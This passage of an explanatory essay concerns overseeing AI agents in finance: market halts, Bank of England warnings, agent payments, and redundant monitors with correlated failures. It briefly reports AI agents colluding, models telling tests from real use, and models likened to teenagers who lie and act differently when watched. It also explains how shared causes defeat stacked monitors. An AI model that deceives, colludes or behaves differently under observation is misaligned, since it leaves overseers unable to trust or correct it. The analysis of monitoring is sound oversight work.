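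The American evidence is more reassuring but not very strong. The working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020, but three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them almost immediately, so traders hardly had time to rush to trade before them. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) studied pauses in single shares on Nasdaq and found that traders did behave differently when they expected one. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders work out what a share was worth, but afterwards prices were more volatile and trading was more expensive.

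The danger probably depends on the design. China's thresholds were close together, and the second shut the market for the day. The first two American thresholds are six percentage points apart and trigger only short halts.

### What the Bank of England has said about agents

The Bank of England is now considering whether AI agents will need similar safeguards. Its warnings go back to at least May 2024, when Jonathan Hall said in a speech that trading agents might collude in ways that were hard to detect, or make shocks worse, and that heads of trading would be held responsible (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees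 No Systemic AI Risk*).

The same parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in an April 2026 letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

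By the summer, Breeden (2026) was more direct about human approval. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal, she said that existing rules had not been written with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". She thought more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability might be necessary, but she didn't argue for removing people altogether, and she left most of the details as questions.

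For trading, she asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also asked whether developers could build public policy objectives into the goals that agents pursue. The Bank's joint simulation project with the BIS and the Bundesbank may help answer both questions. A market-wide halt seems easier, because exchanges already have one and it works without anyone knowing why the agents are selling. To build in a public objective, someone would have to decide what an agent should do when selling in a panic would benefit its client but harm the market.

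Until now, agents have mostly recommended purchases and left people to pay. Breeden expects companies to automate payment too, so that a customer could tell an agent to refill the fridge. Breeden asked how the customer would give secure consent, especially to a series of purchases, and who would bear the loss if the agent paid the wrong amount or a fraudster deceived it.

The obvious way for a customer to consent to her agent's purchases is to give it a standing permission. She might let it spend up to £60 a week on groceries at two named shops for three months. She would then be over the loop for routine purchases such as milk, but the agent would have to ask before spending £300. The permission limits her loss but doesn't settle who should bear it if the agent spends £60 on food she can't eat.

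On 12 November Hall repeated his concerns, saying that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and "multi-agent dynamics".

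Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, in the November assessment, the committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, but wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. The committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended.

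In an invented example, 200,000 customers of one bank each have £10,000 in savings and an agent that looks for the best interest rate. A rival bank raises its rate one morning, and the agents move £2 billion by noon. Every customer has permitted their agent to make the transfer. A limit on the bank's total daily outflow would slow this down, but customers who expected the limit to take effect might tell their agents to move the money sooner, much as traders may sell before a trading halt.

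Business Quarter also reports results from an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms behave:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to 150%, so many firms reported more than one kind. Nearly half had agents that take actions within limits, which suggests that part of what Breeden described had already begun. The categories don't show whether anyone could interrupt those actions in time.

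### Can machines watch machines?

When people can't check every action an agent takes, another program can monitor them all, at any hour, and act within a fraction of a second. In the test of Claude Code's permission requests, the classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. EU trading rules also require a firm's monitoring system to alert staff within five seconds of suspicious activity.

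The obvious way to improve on one monitor is to add more. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and they fail independently, two of them together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. But monitors often fail for the same reason. They may have learned from the same data, or read the same false message. Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants use a simple formula for faults of this kind:

chance that all miss = β × q + [(1 − β) × q]ⁿ

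Here q is the chance that one monitor misses a harmful action, n is the number of monitors, and β is the share of misses that come from a cause affecting all of them. With q at 10%, the results are:

| Number of monitors | No shared causes (β = 0) | Some shared causes (β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% |

In the right-hand column, the figure stays at 3% or higher no matter how many monitors are added. Adding one monitor that fails for different reasons would help more than adding ten of the same kind.

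There is good evidence that independence is hard to achieve. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each through a million tests. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Language models also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

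A very simple monitor may be the most independent. A cap on spending or a count of repeated orders doesn't use the agent's messages, so no message can influence it. But it can't distinguish a sensible order from a foolish one of the same size, which a monitor that reads the messages is meant to do, so the two are likely to miss different problems.

Testing a monitor in advance is also becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research by more than 100 experts, says models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. According to now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, a Hong Kong news report, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. She concluded that a human must be responsible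 for them.

Some of that responsibility can't be passed to a monitor. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. At a strict setting, the monitor stops 9 of the 10 but also blocks 1,000 harmless actions. At a looser setting, it stops 7 and blocks 50 harmless ones. The strict setting prevents two more harmful actions but causes 950 more interruptions, which is probably worthwhile if the harmful actions are payments to criminals, but probably not if they are emails with the wrong attachment. Somebody has to choose the setting, answer for that choice, and decide who may turn the system back on after a stop.

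### Mandatory approval or limits set beforehand?

The best argument for mandatory approval is that a limit covers only the dangers its designer foresaw. A cap of 200 cartons would not have accounted for the end of the school's sports day, but a manager who knew it was over would have rejected the next order. Some decisions also matter enough that people want another person to make them. Someone who loses her benefits can explain her circumstances to an official, who can consider details that a fixed threshold leaves out.

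That argument holds only if the reviewer has time, independent information and the power to refuse, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County mostly did. A law requiring approval can't give a Patriot crew another minute or let a supermarket manager see the other thirty-nine orders.

Limits apply to the ten-thousandth action as strictly as to the first. People can debate them publicly and test them before anything goes wrong. A limit placed where systems meet can also respond to a total that no single overseer sees. But somebody must choose the number, and a bad choice can make things worse, as China's did.

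Limits set beforehand work better than human approval for actions that are fast or very numerous, because approval would come too late or become automatic. Approval makes more sense for decisions that are rare, serious and hard to reverse, provided that the reviewer has what she needs to judge them. Many systems need both a limit that stops the machine and a person who must agree before it restarts.

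Some failures would escape both. The colluding programs in Calvano's simulation charged steady prices that any reasonable cap would have allowed and any owner would have approved. Robodebt's demands were mostly for plausible amounts. A limit on results instead of actions might have caught the false debts. For example, a rule could stop the program if investigators check a random sample of debts each week and find more than a few of them wrong. In the group of Michigan fraud findings that the state re-examined, 93% were wrong, so a sample of 20 would have contained about 19 false accusations. One person with access to the employers' records could have found them in perhaps a week.
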